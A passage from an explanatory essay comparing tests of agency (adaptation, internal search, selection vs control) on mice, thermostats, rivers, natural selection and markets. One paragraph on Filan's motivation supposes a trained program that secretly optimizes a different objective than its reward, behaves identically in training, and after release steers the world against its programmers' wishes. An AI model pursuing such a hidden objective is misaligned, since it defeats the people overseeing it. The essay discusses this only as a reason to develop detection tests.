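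*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that we can't tell whether something is an agent from its behaviour alone, since systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. It excludes the thermostat, for example, because nothing inside the device evaluates alternative actions. The same objection applies to the river, but MEG gives the maximum score to both.

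## Adaptation and internal search: would the system act differently?

The thermostat and the river get the same goal-directedness score because a goal predicts what each does in its normal surroundings. Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy to a change in the effects of its actions. For example, if a firm knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. Applying this definition usually takes experiments, because it concerns what a system would do in other circumstances.

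### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues make the definition precise using the example of a mouse that starts on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that knows these odds goes right.

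Three object-level variables describe what happens in a single trial: the mouse's move, the square it reaches, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on its causes. The three mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing a move, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual placement of the cheese. Putting the mouse in the left-hand square changes an object-level variable once. Putting the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten changes a mechanism, and over many trials the mouse can learn this and adjust its rule.

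An experimenter can find out whether one mechanism affects another by changing the first, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the second responds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose, it also starts going left, because that is now the best way to reach the right-hand square. A diagram of the results therefore has arrows from both the cheese and the ice to the mouse's rule.

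Only the arrow from the cheese marks a decision. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow a terminal edge, and it has to meet two conditions. First, the mouse must still respond to the change even if the thing that changed has no further effects. This is true of the cheese, but the mouse would stop responding to the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The cheese is therefore the goal, and the mouse's position is only a means to it. Second, the response must disappear if the mouse's own move has no effects. If the ice carried the mouse to a random square whichever way it set off, the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved.

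### Lucky fits

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticize the agent-or-device test, which they describe as measuring how far a goal compresses a record of behaviour. Such a test is based only on what a system does, so a lucky fit can be misclassified as the pursuit of a goal.

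The rock is a weak example of this mistake because, like CAP, it has only one output, and the agent-or-device test either gives no verdict on such a system or favours calling it a device. A clockwork toy is a better example. Suppose its gears happen to produce the exact sequence of 20 left and right turns that leads out of a maze. If the observer's rules are all the possible sequences of turns, the device description gives the record a probability of about one in a million. If the observer's goals are ten possible exits, the agent description gives the same record a probability of about one in 210, so the test favours calling the toy an agent by about 5,000 to one. But if someone moves the exit, the toy makes the same turns as before, so it fails the adaptation test.

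Kenton and colleagues also object that when behaviour is already very simple, describing it in terms of a goal can't make the description shorter. The mouse chooses once between two moves, and "go right" is at least as short as any description of what it wants. The mouse can still pass the adaptation test, which depends on whether it would go left if the cheese moved.

### A thermostat with and without its designers

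Kenton and colleagues give two verdicts on the thermostat. In THERMOSTAT, an engineer could replace the heater with a machine that cools the room by one when it is on and lets it warm by one when it is off. If the room started at 5, the thermostat would keep the machine on, and the temperature would fall to 1 and stay there. The thermostat's rule wouldn't change, so by their test the thermostat alone is not an agent. Opening a window wouldn't change the rule either, because the heater would run longer only as a result of the room spending longer below the setpoint. The thermostat can therefore fail this test and still meet the standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who required only negative feedback.

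But if the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on above the setpoint. The thermostat's rule does depend on what the heater does, through the designers' choice, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement learning systems. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy stays fixed once training ends. They concede that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

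In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. One of the researchers replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. The researcher wanted a separate category of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. People would qualify, but ants probably wouldn't quite.

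In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that adaptation can be more or less effective and can happen at different speeds. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. Seen this way, the two verdicts on the thermostat apply to different timescales. A thermostat follows the same rule all winter, but designers adapt new models to changes in heaters.

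The slower kind of adaptation is harder to test. Nobody can rerun the history of thermostat design with different heaters, but we can ask the designers what they would have done. One of the researchers accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and saw the main benefit as conceptual, because an experiment that is possible in principle helps clarify the idea of an agent.

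### A cap and its maker

CAP also fails the test alone but passes when combined with its creation process. If a manufacturer starts making bottles with wider necks, the old caps no longer fit, but the manufacturer will make wider ones. This adaptation distinguishes the cap from the rock, even though both stop water by filling a hole. No one chose the rock's size to suit the pipe. If a plumber had searched a beach for a rock that fitted, the rock and the plumber together would pass.

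The test can therefore identify products of optimization, which is what one of Filan's commenters wanted. The earth's crust would be the same if hotels needed a different kind of ground, so it isn't the product of optimization for more Holiday Inns. Human livers would be much the same if good health didn't help people earn money, so nothing shaped them to raise bank balances.

The verdict still depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. An observer who records the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings would label the blueprint a decision and accurate readings its goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If the observer instead leaves out the accuracy of the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but its goal is now to produce that kind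 of thermometer. By the same reasoning, someone who records only the width of caps and the amount of spilled water would label the cap's width a decision. Kenton and colleagues find such labels reasonable because somebody did decide to make that kind of object, but the label doesn't mean that the decision happened inside the cap.

### A river that cuts its own bed

RIVER fails the test because its rule never changes. When someone closed the gate, pushing left no longer moved the water, but the water kept pushing left. Real rivers can change their channels. Geologists call a stream graded when its slope is in balance with the sediment it has to carry. Mackin (1948) compared its response to disturbance with Le Chatelier's law in chemistry, by which a system in equilibrium tends to shift so as to absorb a stress. A graded stream absorbs a disturbance mainly by changing its slope.

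The Texas Department of Transportation's guidance *Graded Stream and Poised Stream Modification* gives the example of a cutoff, a new channel that bypasses a bend. The shorter route is steeper, so the water carries more sediment and scours the bed, which makes the slope gentler again. Farther downstream, the river can't carry the extra sediment and drops it, which builds up the bed until the slope below the deposit is steep enough to move the sediment on.

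This looks like adaptation. If we treat the river's slope as its policy, the policy changes whenever that slope starts to carry away more or less sediment than before. By the informal definition, a river that can erode its bed seems to pass, though it takes years to adapt, while the same river in a concrete channel fails.

The formal definition gives a different result, because it requires the response to disappear when the slope has no effects. Suppose dredgers remove a fixed amount of sediment from the upper part of the channel each day, so that the slope no longer affects how much leaves. If they start removing more than arrives, the upper bed still sinks and the slope becomes gentler. The bed changes because it is losing sediment, regardless of what a different slope would achieve. The mouse on the ice would not change its rule in an equivalent situation.

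Some real mice might fail for the same reason. An animal that learns by trial and error may change its habits when food starts to arrive more often, even if nothing it does makes a difference. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents always respond optimally and never switch between equally good rules without a reason. Their proof that the method correctly identifies decisions also assumes that only decisions have terminal edges leading to their mechanisms, so it can't show whether a borderline system that meets both conditions makes decisions.

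### When does a rule change?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Anyone can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. Their method finds an agent only in the version that has them, although both versions describe essentially the same mouse.

The objection also applies to a slightly more elaborate thermostat. Suppose it reverses its rule whenever the room gets no closer to the setpoint for three steps in a row. If the cooling machine replaces the heater and the room starts at 5, the temperature falls to 2. The thermostat then reverses its rule, and the room warms to 9 and settles into the usual band. An observer who counts past temperatures as part of the thermostat's input will see a single fixed rule that includes when to reverse, even though the thermostat seems to have adapted.

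In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, one of them replied that repetition provides a natural dividing line between the object level and the mechanisms. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. What happens within one round is object-level, and whatever carries over to later rounds belongs to the mechanisms. This works if it is clear where a round begins and ends. The self-reversing thermostat's reversal is a change of policy if a round is a single step, but part of an unchanged policy if a round is a whole winter. Another commenter pointed out that a single event can make people change their policy mid-round, and that others can take this into account when deciding what to do.

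An observer who counts the reversal as a change of policy should still not conclude that this thermostat fully passes, because, like the riverbed, it responds even when its own output has no effect. If someone disconnected the heater, the thermostat would still reverse its rule whenever the room got no closer to the setpoint.

### Comparing outputs before choosing one

An action can't be influenced by its own effects, because they come later. A commenter on the adaptation test pointed out that the mouse's rule must therefore depend on something that already exists, such as a memory or an expectation of where the cheese will be. The commenter added that an observer has to decide what counts as such a representation. Hubinger and colleagues' test considers only what is inside the system. To pass, the system must search through its options for those that score well on an objective it represents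 explicitly.

CAP and RIVER fail because neither contains an objective or compares options. THERMOSTAT contains its target, the number on its dial, but fails because it compares the temperature with that target and never compares one output with another.

A small change to the program would let the thermostat pass. Suppose it predicts the next temperature for each output and chooses the output that brings the room closer to 9, or "off" if there is a tie. At 5, it predicts 6 with the heater on and 4 with it off, so it turns the heater on. At 9, both predictions are one degree away, so it chooses "off". This planning thermostat does exactly what the ordinary one does at all 16 temperatures, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their normal behaviour. It is unclear whether comparing two options counts as a search, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and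 precise definition of an optimizer.

Planning alone doesn't help when the cooling machine replaces the heater, because the thermostat still predicts that "on" will warm the room. If the thermostat also learns from experience, it will discover that "off" now warms the room and adjust its choices. If someone then disconnects the machine, the thermostat will learn that neither output makes a difference, and it will choose "off" at every temperature. Its response to temperature thus disappears when its output has no effect, as the adaptation test requires.

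| Thermostat | Recovers when "on" cools the room | Passes the adaptation test alone | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule | No | No | No |
| Reverses its rule after three steps without progress | Yes | No | No |
| Plans with fixed predictions | No | No | Yes |
| Plans and learns from experience | Yes | Yes, if learning counts as a change of policy | Yes |

MacDermott and colleagues mention a result that an agent must have a causal model to adapt, which would connect the two tests. The self-reversing thermostat suggests that recovering from one particular change requires much less than a causal model.

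Ordinary thermostats have little need to search, because their designers can work out the right output for each situation in advance. Hubinger and colleagues describe this trade-off with a simple model. A training or design process has P bits of optimization power to spend on a system that will face N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Giving the system an internal search costs f bits, and the search then adds x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

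(P − f) ÷ N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building in a search that adds 10 bits per situation uses up 400 of them. With two situations, as for a thermostat, the search lowers the total from 500 bits per situation to 310. With 100 situations, it raises the total from 10 bits per situation to 16. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why search is more useful for playing chess, with its many situations, than for heating a room. It also shows that the creation process and the finished system can divide the same work between them in different proportions.

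Filan wanted a structural test because programmers could write code that contains an optimizer without realising it. They might train a program to choose actions that earn a high reward, and the trained program might do this by searching for actions that score well on some other measure. If the two measures agreed during training, the programmers couldn't detect the difference from the program's behaviour, but after release it might steer the world somewhere they didn't want. Running the program to find out would defeat the purpose of the test, so Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against the source code. The result also had to stay the same once they fully understood that code. For example, gradient ascent, which improves its answer a little at each step, is still an optimization algorithm to someone who knows exactly how it works.

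Such a check is easy for the planning thermostat, whose program contains two predictions and a comparison. It is much harder for a neural network, which consists of a huge number of learned weights. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because researchers had only a limited ability to interpret what happens inside one. Their test also assumes that search is what makes a system pursue a coherent objective, but they wrote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

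### Controllers that never search

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition, which covers selection processes but excludes controllers that don't contain a selection process. The two sides disagree most clearly about plants. Hubinger and colleagues think a plant merely carries out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats. No part of a plant seems to represent a target, but plants achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, and Demski considers them relatively agentic.

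A guided missile may fail the search test even though it is more sophisticated than a thermostat. It can track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. If it never compares alternative courses, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The program that minimized (x − 3)² by algebra fails for the same reason.

Selection is also easier to measure than control. A selection process has an explicit list of options and a way to score them, so an observer can compare its choice with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so an observer has to work out what else could have happened and often guess the goal. An observer would have to do this for the ordinary thermostat, but the planning thermostat provides its own options and scores. Demski thinks someone could still invent a measure of "control power" that gave very low scores to bottle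 caps and high scores to systems with complicated feedback, whether or not they searched.

A controller that contains a search can search well but control badly, because the search finds the options that look best in the controller's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. When "on" cools the room, the planning thermostat with fixed predictions still always picks the option it scores highest, and the room's temperature still falls to 1.

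Demski would rather study several distinctions separately, but doesn't claim that Hubinger and colleagues drew theirs in the wrong place. Selection and control may even be two ways of analysing the same system, such as a chess program.

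## Natural selection

The adaptation test counts a reflex as an agent only in combination with the evolution that produced it, so it matters whether natural selection itself could pass a test of agency. It is hard to know what to test, because natural selection is a process rather than an object like a thermostat. In this process, inherited traits become more or less common because some of them help their carriers leave more descendants.

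### Choosing a system and a goal

The agent could be a gene, with the goal of making copies of itself, or an organism, with the goal of leaving descendants. It could also be a lineage, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, or a population, whose output would be its mix of types. It could also be the process of selection itself.

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of thinking about agency in evolution. Type 1 thinking treats something that has evolved as an agent. For example, a biologist might say that a cactus wants to survive and grows spines to keep herbivores away. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, as Darwin did when he described it as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world for useful variations.

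Okasha, interviewed in Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, considers type 1 thinking useful in certain cases and type 2 generally bad, because selection is a mechanical process with no foresight or goal. He suspects type 2 thinking survives because people treat the simplest kind of selection as typical. In that kind, several variants compete in a fixed environment, the fittest takes over, and the population's average fitness rises to a maximum.

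Even the claim that selection maximizes fitness can mean four different things. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about each individual's fitness. Either kind can be about where evolution stops or which way it is heading. All four claims are true in the simplest kind of selection, but a small change to the model makes two of them false.

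### A population that evolves to do worse

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that every member of a large population inherits one of the two strategies, meets others at random, and multiplies at a rate equal to its average payoff. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, then

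fitness of a cooperator = 3x
fitness of a defector = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x
mean fitness = 1 + 3x − x².

With 99% cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is 2.97, a defector's is 4.96, and the mean is 2.99. What happens next follows from the replicator equation, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives from these growth rates:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its fitness − mean fitness).

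Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, by 1 + x, so their share keeps growing. Cooperators fall to half the population after about 2.5 units of time and to 1% after about 6.6. Mean fitness falls throughout, from 2.99 towards 1.

| | Where evolution stops | On the way there |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | At its lowest possible value, 1 | Falls continuously |
| Fitness of each individual, given what the others do | As high as it can be, since a lone cooperator would get 0 | A growing share of individuals have the better strategy |

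Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Birch points out that mean fitness is rarely at its maximum in such a state. Mean fitness can also fall when individuals' fitness doesn't depend on how common the other types are, as in a two-gene model that the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed in 1964. It falls partly because sexual reproduction breaks up the combinations of genes that made the parents fit.

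### What Fisher proved

In 1930, the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness for inherited reasons. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seemed to rule out any fall in mean fitness. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, writes that essentially everyone took it as a claim about how populations change over the long term. That included Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height is mean fitness. In 1972, George Price worked out that Fisher's theorem described only part of the change in mean fitness.

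Baez proves a simple version for types that copy themselves without sex:

rate of change of mean fitness = variance in fitness + average rate of change of each type's own fitness.

In the prisoner's dilemma with 99% cooperators, the variance in fitness is 0.039. If each type's fitness stayed the same, mean fitness would rise at that rate, because defectors, the fitter type, are spreading. But as they spread, everyone meets fewer cooperators, so both types lose fitness, at an average rate of 0.059. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.020. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

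Fisher did not expect mean fitness to go on rising. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a formula that Fisher gave ten pages after the theorem:

rate of change of mean fitness = W − D − M/C.

W is the variance from the theorem, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, M is mean fitness, C is a constant, and M/C allows for crowding. An individual's environment includes its neighbours. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) gives an example much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish individuals spread and everyone suffers from having more selfish companions. Gardner classes that loss as deterioration of the environment, so the 0.059 would be part of D.

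Biologists still disagree about whether the variance term should be called the effect of natural selection. Gardner thinks it should, and that leaving out the rest is a strength. The theorem correctly predicts that selfishness will spread, which it would not if populations always moved towards higher mean fitness. Birch objects that selection changes how common each gene is, which changes how much each gene helps its carriers, so selection also causes at least some of the deterioration. The 2026 paper *Causal attribution by the chain rule* accepts that the theorem, by holding each gene's average effect fixed, doesn't fully account for selection's effect on mean fitness.

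Okasha has suggested that Fisher's theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that the claim is empty in cases like the prisoner's dilemma, because selection can't act there without changing the environment. Birch seems to be right in this example, since the model has no weather, mutation or disease, and only selection could have lowered mean fitness. The theorem gives the direction in which the mix of types changes, without identifying a goal that the population gets closer to.

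### Individuals that act as if they maximize

Grafen thinks mean fitness was never the right quantity. When biologists ask whether an eye has the best shape, they compare shapes that an animal could have. Maximizing mean fitness would mean choosing among gene frequencies for a whole population, which no animal can do. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, therefore starts with a separate problem for each individual of finding the possible body or behaviour that gives it the highest fitness. Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to prove that the solutions to these problems match what happens to genes.

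The simplest proof uses two conditions. The first, no scope for selection, means that no gene would change in frequency, not even an imaginary one assigned to individuals however we liked. The second, no potential for selection, means that no possible alternative body or behaviour would spread after appearing in one individual. Both conditions hold if and only if every individual has solved its problem. The proof assumes that an individual's number of offspring depends only on its own characteristics, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, although the wider project includes more complicated models.

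These results don't guarantee that evolution will reach such a state. Birch's example is sickle-cell anaemia. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with two copies or none. The gene's frequency in a population can become constant, but some children will always inherit two copies or none. The population has stopped evolving at that gene without meeting Grafen's conditions, because an imaginary gene found only in people with one copy would still spread. Birch concludes that theory alone may never justify a general claim that selection maximizes fitness. He recommends looking for claims that hold under certain conditions and checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

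An individual can also pass on its genes by helping relatives. To allow for this, inclusive fitness removes the effects of other individuals' actions on an individual's own reproduction and adds the individual's effects on others, multiplied by how closely related they are. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

Relatedness can reverse the result of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The advantage of cooperating is 2r − (1 − r)(1 + x). When r is 0, the advantage is always negative and defectors take over. When r is ½, it is positive for every mixed population, so cooperators take over and mean fitness rises towards 3.

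In a group of genetically identical members, relatedness (r) is 1 and no member can gain by exploiting the others. Gardner and Grafen argued in 2009 that the only groups that count as units of adaptation are these clonal groups and, to a lesser extent, groups that suppress competition over reproduction. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* finds that this result depends on how one understands the link between group selection and group optimization.

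### Conflict inside an organism

Okasha holds that an organism resembles an agent only if its traits evolved to serve one overall goal, its own fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. Some flowering plants lack it. For example, some grow stamens, the organs that make pollen, but produce no pollen because genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, block its production. Mitochondria pass only through the female line, so pollen does not help these genes spread. It makes little sense to ask what the whole plant is trying to do, but the lack of pollen is easy to understand if we treat the mitochondrial genes as having their own goal.

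Okasha doesn't think that genes are literally agents, since DNA is a fairly inert molecule. In a later paper, *Concepts of agency in biology*, Okasha calls describing genes as agents "as-if agency", which helps explain how things evolved without implying that they have an agent's attributes. In a reply to Okasha, *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) agrees that the concept is useful and justifies it by the predictions it helps biologists make. Biologists work out what an organism would do if it were perfectly suited to its circumstances, then check whether it does. When it doesn't, they have usually misunderstood something about its biology.

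Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle which level to treat as the agent. In the red fire ant, workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. We could describe this equally well as a gene eliminating its competitor or as workers, acting as whole organisms, attacking queens that smell different. Similarly, we could say that the plant without pollen puts up with its mitochondria. Human beings have conflicting desires and are still agents, so Wilson thinks that unity comes in degrees. If so, the plant without pollen is a weaker example of an agent than other plants, and a biologist doesn't have to treat its genes as the agents instead.

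### Testing the population

We can run the formal tests on a population whose members play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it has 100 members, so the number of cooperators can be anything from 0 to 100. If we ignore chance, 100 of these 101 starting states lead to a population with no cooperators. The exception is the state with 100 cooperators, where there are no defectors to spread. If someone replaces half of the defectors with cooperators, the cooperators die out again. The population therefore passes Flint's basin test, with a score of log₂(100/1), or 6.6 bits.

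Its optimization power depends on the goal. If we rank the 101 states by mean fitness, universal defection comes last, so every state is at least as good and the score is zero. The population would have scored 5.7 bits if it had stayed at 99 cooperators. If we rank the states by number of defectors, the final state comes first.

A natural baseline for that second ranking is a population without selection, where chance decides whose descendants survive. Each of the 100 individuals is then equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone alive later. The single defector has a 1% chance, so universal defection scores 6.6 bits. When outcomes are ranked by mean fitness, universal defection scores zero against any baseline, because no outcome is worse.

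The goal-directedness score, MEG, is wrong in a different way. If we treat each change in the mix as a choice between more cooperators and more defectors, the population always chooses the direction that lowers mean fitness. Mean fitness therefore predicts every choice, and MEG gives it the maximum score, as it did for the thermostat wired backwards. The formula Everitt and colleagues used gives −1 instead.

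The adaptation test shows that the population does respond to changes in payoffs. Suppose someone fines each defector an amount F in every encounter. Cooperators then have the advantage whenever x is below F − 1. If the fine is between 1 and 2, the population settles at x = F − 1 from any mixed starting state, so a fine of 1.3 leads to 30% cooperators and a fine of 1.8 leads to 80%. The fine works much like the dial on a thermostat, except that it is part of the environment rather than the population.

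If payoffs no longer affected how many offspring anyone had, the fine would make no difference. The population therefore meets the condition that the eroding riverbed failed, because its response disappears when its own behaviour has no effect. This assumes that an observer treats each generation as a new round and heredity as what carries over between rounds.

A population that aimed at high mean fitness would also respond to changes that affect all its members equally. Suppose everyone gets a fitness bonus of 10 whenever most of the population cooperates. Preserving a cooperative majority would then do far more for mean fitness than before, but defectors would spread exactly as they did without the bonus, because they receive it too. By this test, the population adapts to differences in fitness between its members, and mean fitness isn't its goal.

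A rule still describes the process better than any goal. "The type with the higher payoff grows" predicts the result whether there is a fine, a bonus or neither. The goal of having as many defectors as possible gives the wrong prediction once the fine is large enough. The goal of each individual having the best strategy available predicts all three results, but only because it restates the rule. As with the river, a goal that predicts no better than a rule fails the agent-or-device test. Goals are more useful for describing organisms, because Gardner's method can predict what an animal will do without tracing the history of its genes. This is a reason to accept Okasha's distinction between organisms and the process that shaped them.

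### Valleys, chance and apparent foresight

Describing natural selection as pursuing a goal and describing it as following a rule lead to different predictions when the way to a better state is through a worse one. Suppose either of two mutations alone lowers fitness by 1%, but both together raise it by 5%. An agent that wanted higher fitness and knew this would accept the temporary loss. But in a large population, carriers of a single mutation leave fewer descendants and usually disappear before the second mutation arises. Like the river at the closed gate, the population is stuck. In Wright's landscape, it is on a low peak, separated from a higher one by a valley.

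*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) compares such limits to a word game in which a player must turn HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, making a real word at every step. The player can go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Going through TEAD and TAAD would be shorter, but those are not words. Similarly, an animal that couldn't survive can't be an ancestor of a better one, so there may be no path to the better one.

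Chance can carry a population across a valley, because selection has limited precision. Some individuals leave more or fewer offspring than their fitness would suggest, and in a small population these accidents don't average out. Biologists call the resulting random changes genetic drift. As a rough guide, *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on selection and agency, gives the condition for a difference in fitness to matter as

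size of the fitness difference × effective population size ≥ 1.

The effective population size is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random change. Selection can act on a disadvantage of 1% in a population with an effective size of 10,000, where the product of the two is 100. With an effective size of 50, the product is only 0.5, so carriers of a single mutation survive nearly as often as non-carriers, and one of them may acquire the second mutation.

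Drift also makes selection unreliable at spreading useful traits. In a standard model, at each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and a random one dies. A new mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% has a 1.05% chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1% for a neutral mutation. In a population of 10,000, the same mutation is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one. Even variants with large advantages often die out. The lone defector among 99 cooperators has two thirds more fitness than they do, but its descendants take over only about 40% of the time. An observer who knew exactly which variants were fittest would therefore often be wrong about which one would take over.

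Natural selection can make lineages seem to plan for the future. *Fruit of Preterition* describes a hypothetical tribe that can live in rich gardens or on a poor heath. In the gardens, the tribe grows tenfold in 99% of generations, but a disaster kills everyone in the other 1%. On the heath, it grows by 10% every generation. Average growth is far higher in the gardens, and garden tribes will probably predominate for the first few dozen generations. But a tribe that stays there has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. An observer who arrived late enough would find tribes on the heath and might think their lineages had been cautious, even though none of them had predicted anything.

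A similar effect can preserve traits that harm individuals but help the lineage cope with a changing environment. *Fruit of Preterition* estimates when this is possible. The population must be small enough that selection doesn't remove the trait for harming individuals, but large enough that selection can act on the benefit to the lineage. For a trait with a 1% disadvantage to individuals and a 5% benefit to the lineage, the effective population size must be between 20 and 100. The essay *Optimisation* calls processes like this selective rather than predictive. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the susceptible ones die.

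### Does selection have a represented objective?

Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an optimizer, but critics object that it fails the group's own internal-search test. It isn't clear what system would do the searching, and unlike a thermostat, which contains a setpoint, nature contains no statement of fitness that organisms are scored against.

The critics also point out that what evolution favours depends on what has already evolved. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types with different throat colours. Each type does well when one of the others is common, so the types rise and fall in a repeating cycle. Because the cycle returns to where it began, no fixed ranking could place each population above the one before it. A population that cycles like this could still pass the basin test, which allows a cycle as a target.

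A defender of the classification replied that an optimizer can follow an objective without storing it. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces its estimate y with

y × (1.5 − xy²/2).

This brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4 and the first estimate is 0.4, the next two are 0.472 and 0.498, and the answer is 0.5. The program contains only the formula for the next step and never calculates how far it is from the answer. The defender suggested a looser requirement, that someone could work out the objective fairly easily from how the process operates, without first running the whole process. Natural selection arguably meets this requirement for reproductive success, but not for mean fitness, which the same process can raise or lower.

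The defender also answered the argument from cycles by comparing evolution to a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The program faces a different opponent after each improvement, so its best moves keep changing, but its objective is still checkmate. One critic found this persuasive and gave up much of the case against calling evolution an optimizer, but still saw a difference in where the objective is. A programmer could edit the definition of checkmate in the chess program, whereas the only way to change what evolution favours is to change the environment.

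The disagreement about search is also partly about where the search happens. Selection tries out an enormous number of variants, but only as they live and reproduce, and no component compares them before one takes effect. *Optimisation* warns that people who see no calculation may underestimate how much search has taken place. Under Hubinger and colleagues' strict wording, selection has plenty of search but no clearly represented objective, so it passes only if their definition is relaxed.

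### Selection without offspring

All these examples involve populations whose members reproduce. Arthur argues that selection can also build complex adaptations in a single thing that has no offspring. One example is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that has survived for thousands of years by growing new trunks from the same plant. Another is Gaia, the Earth's living things and environment viewed as one self-regulating system. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that Gaia couldn't have evolved, because there is only one Earth and it doesn't reproduce.

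Arthur's answer starts with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct combination. Someone who spun all the wheels every second and started again each time would need about 10²⁵ years to find it. If each wheel instead stayed in place once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes one wheel at a time, or about a minute and a half with all the unfinished wheels spinning together. The result is the same whether the player uses one lock throughout or makes a new copy at each step, so neither a population nor reproduction is essential. Arthur uses the lock only to illustrate how much faster a search becomes when it keeps its partial successes, and doesn't suggest that evolution has a target combination.

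From this, Arthur derives three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection:

1. A thing's features vary at random over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. The variation is slow enough for earlier gains to survive.

Ordinary natural selection meets these conditions through reproduction and inheritance, but Arthur regards it as only one way to meet them. If the lock's correct letters also changed too often, the lock would lose them as fast as it gained them, and the search would be no better than random guessing. Biologists call the point where this happens the error threshold.

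On this account, the quantity that increases is persistence, which is a much less demanding goal than reproduction, since even an old rock has persisted. Arthur excludes simple sorting, such as pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves, because the finest sieve alone would have given the same result and nothing new appears along the way. Waves that grind down soft pebbles and leave hard ones seem to be simple sorting too.

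A riverbed is harder to exclude. Floods shift its stones more or less at random, and a stone that happens to wedge against its neighbours stays in place while loose ones wash away. Later stones can then wedge against it, so a stable bed may build up piece by piece. If floods are too weak to tear the whole bed apart, the riverbed seems to meet all three conditions, although it has no offspring and few people would call it an adaptation.

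## Markets and price systems

As with natural selection, it isn't obvious which part of a market to test. The traders are people and firms with their own goals. The price rule is whatever process raises and lowers prices. The market as a whole consists of the traders, goods and prices, and it can fail a test that most of its traders pass.

The price rule is the hardest of these to locate. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) points out that the standard theory of competition assumes everyone accepts the going price, which leaves nobody to change it. Economists often fill the gap with an imaginary auctioneer who announces prices, asks how much everyone wants at those prices, and adjusts the prices in response. In real markets, traders change prices by making new offers, so a price rule may be only a summary of what the traders do.

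### Knowledge that nobody has in full

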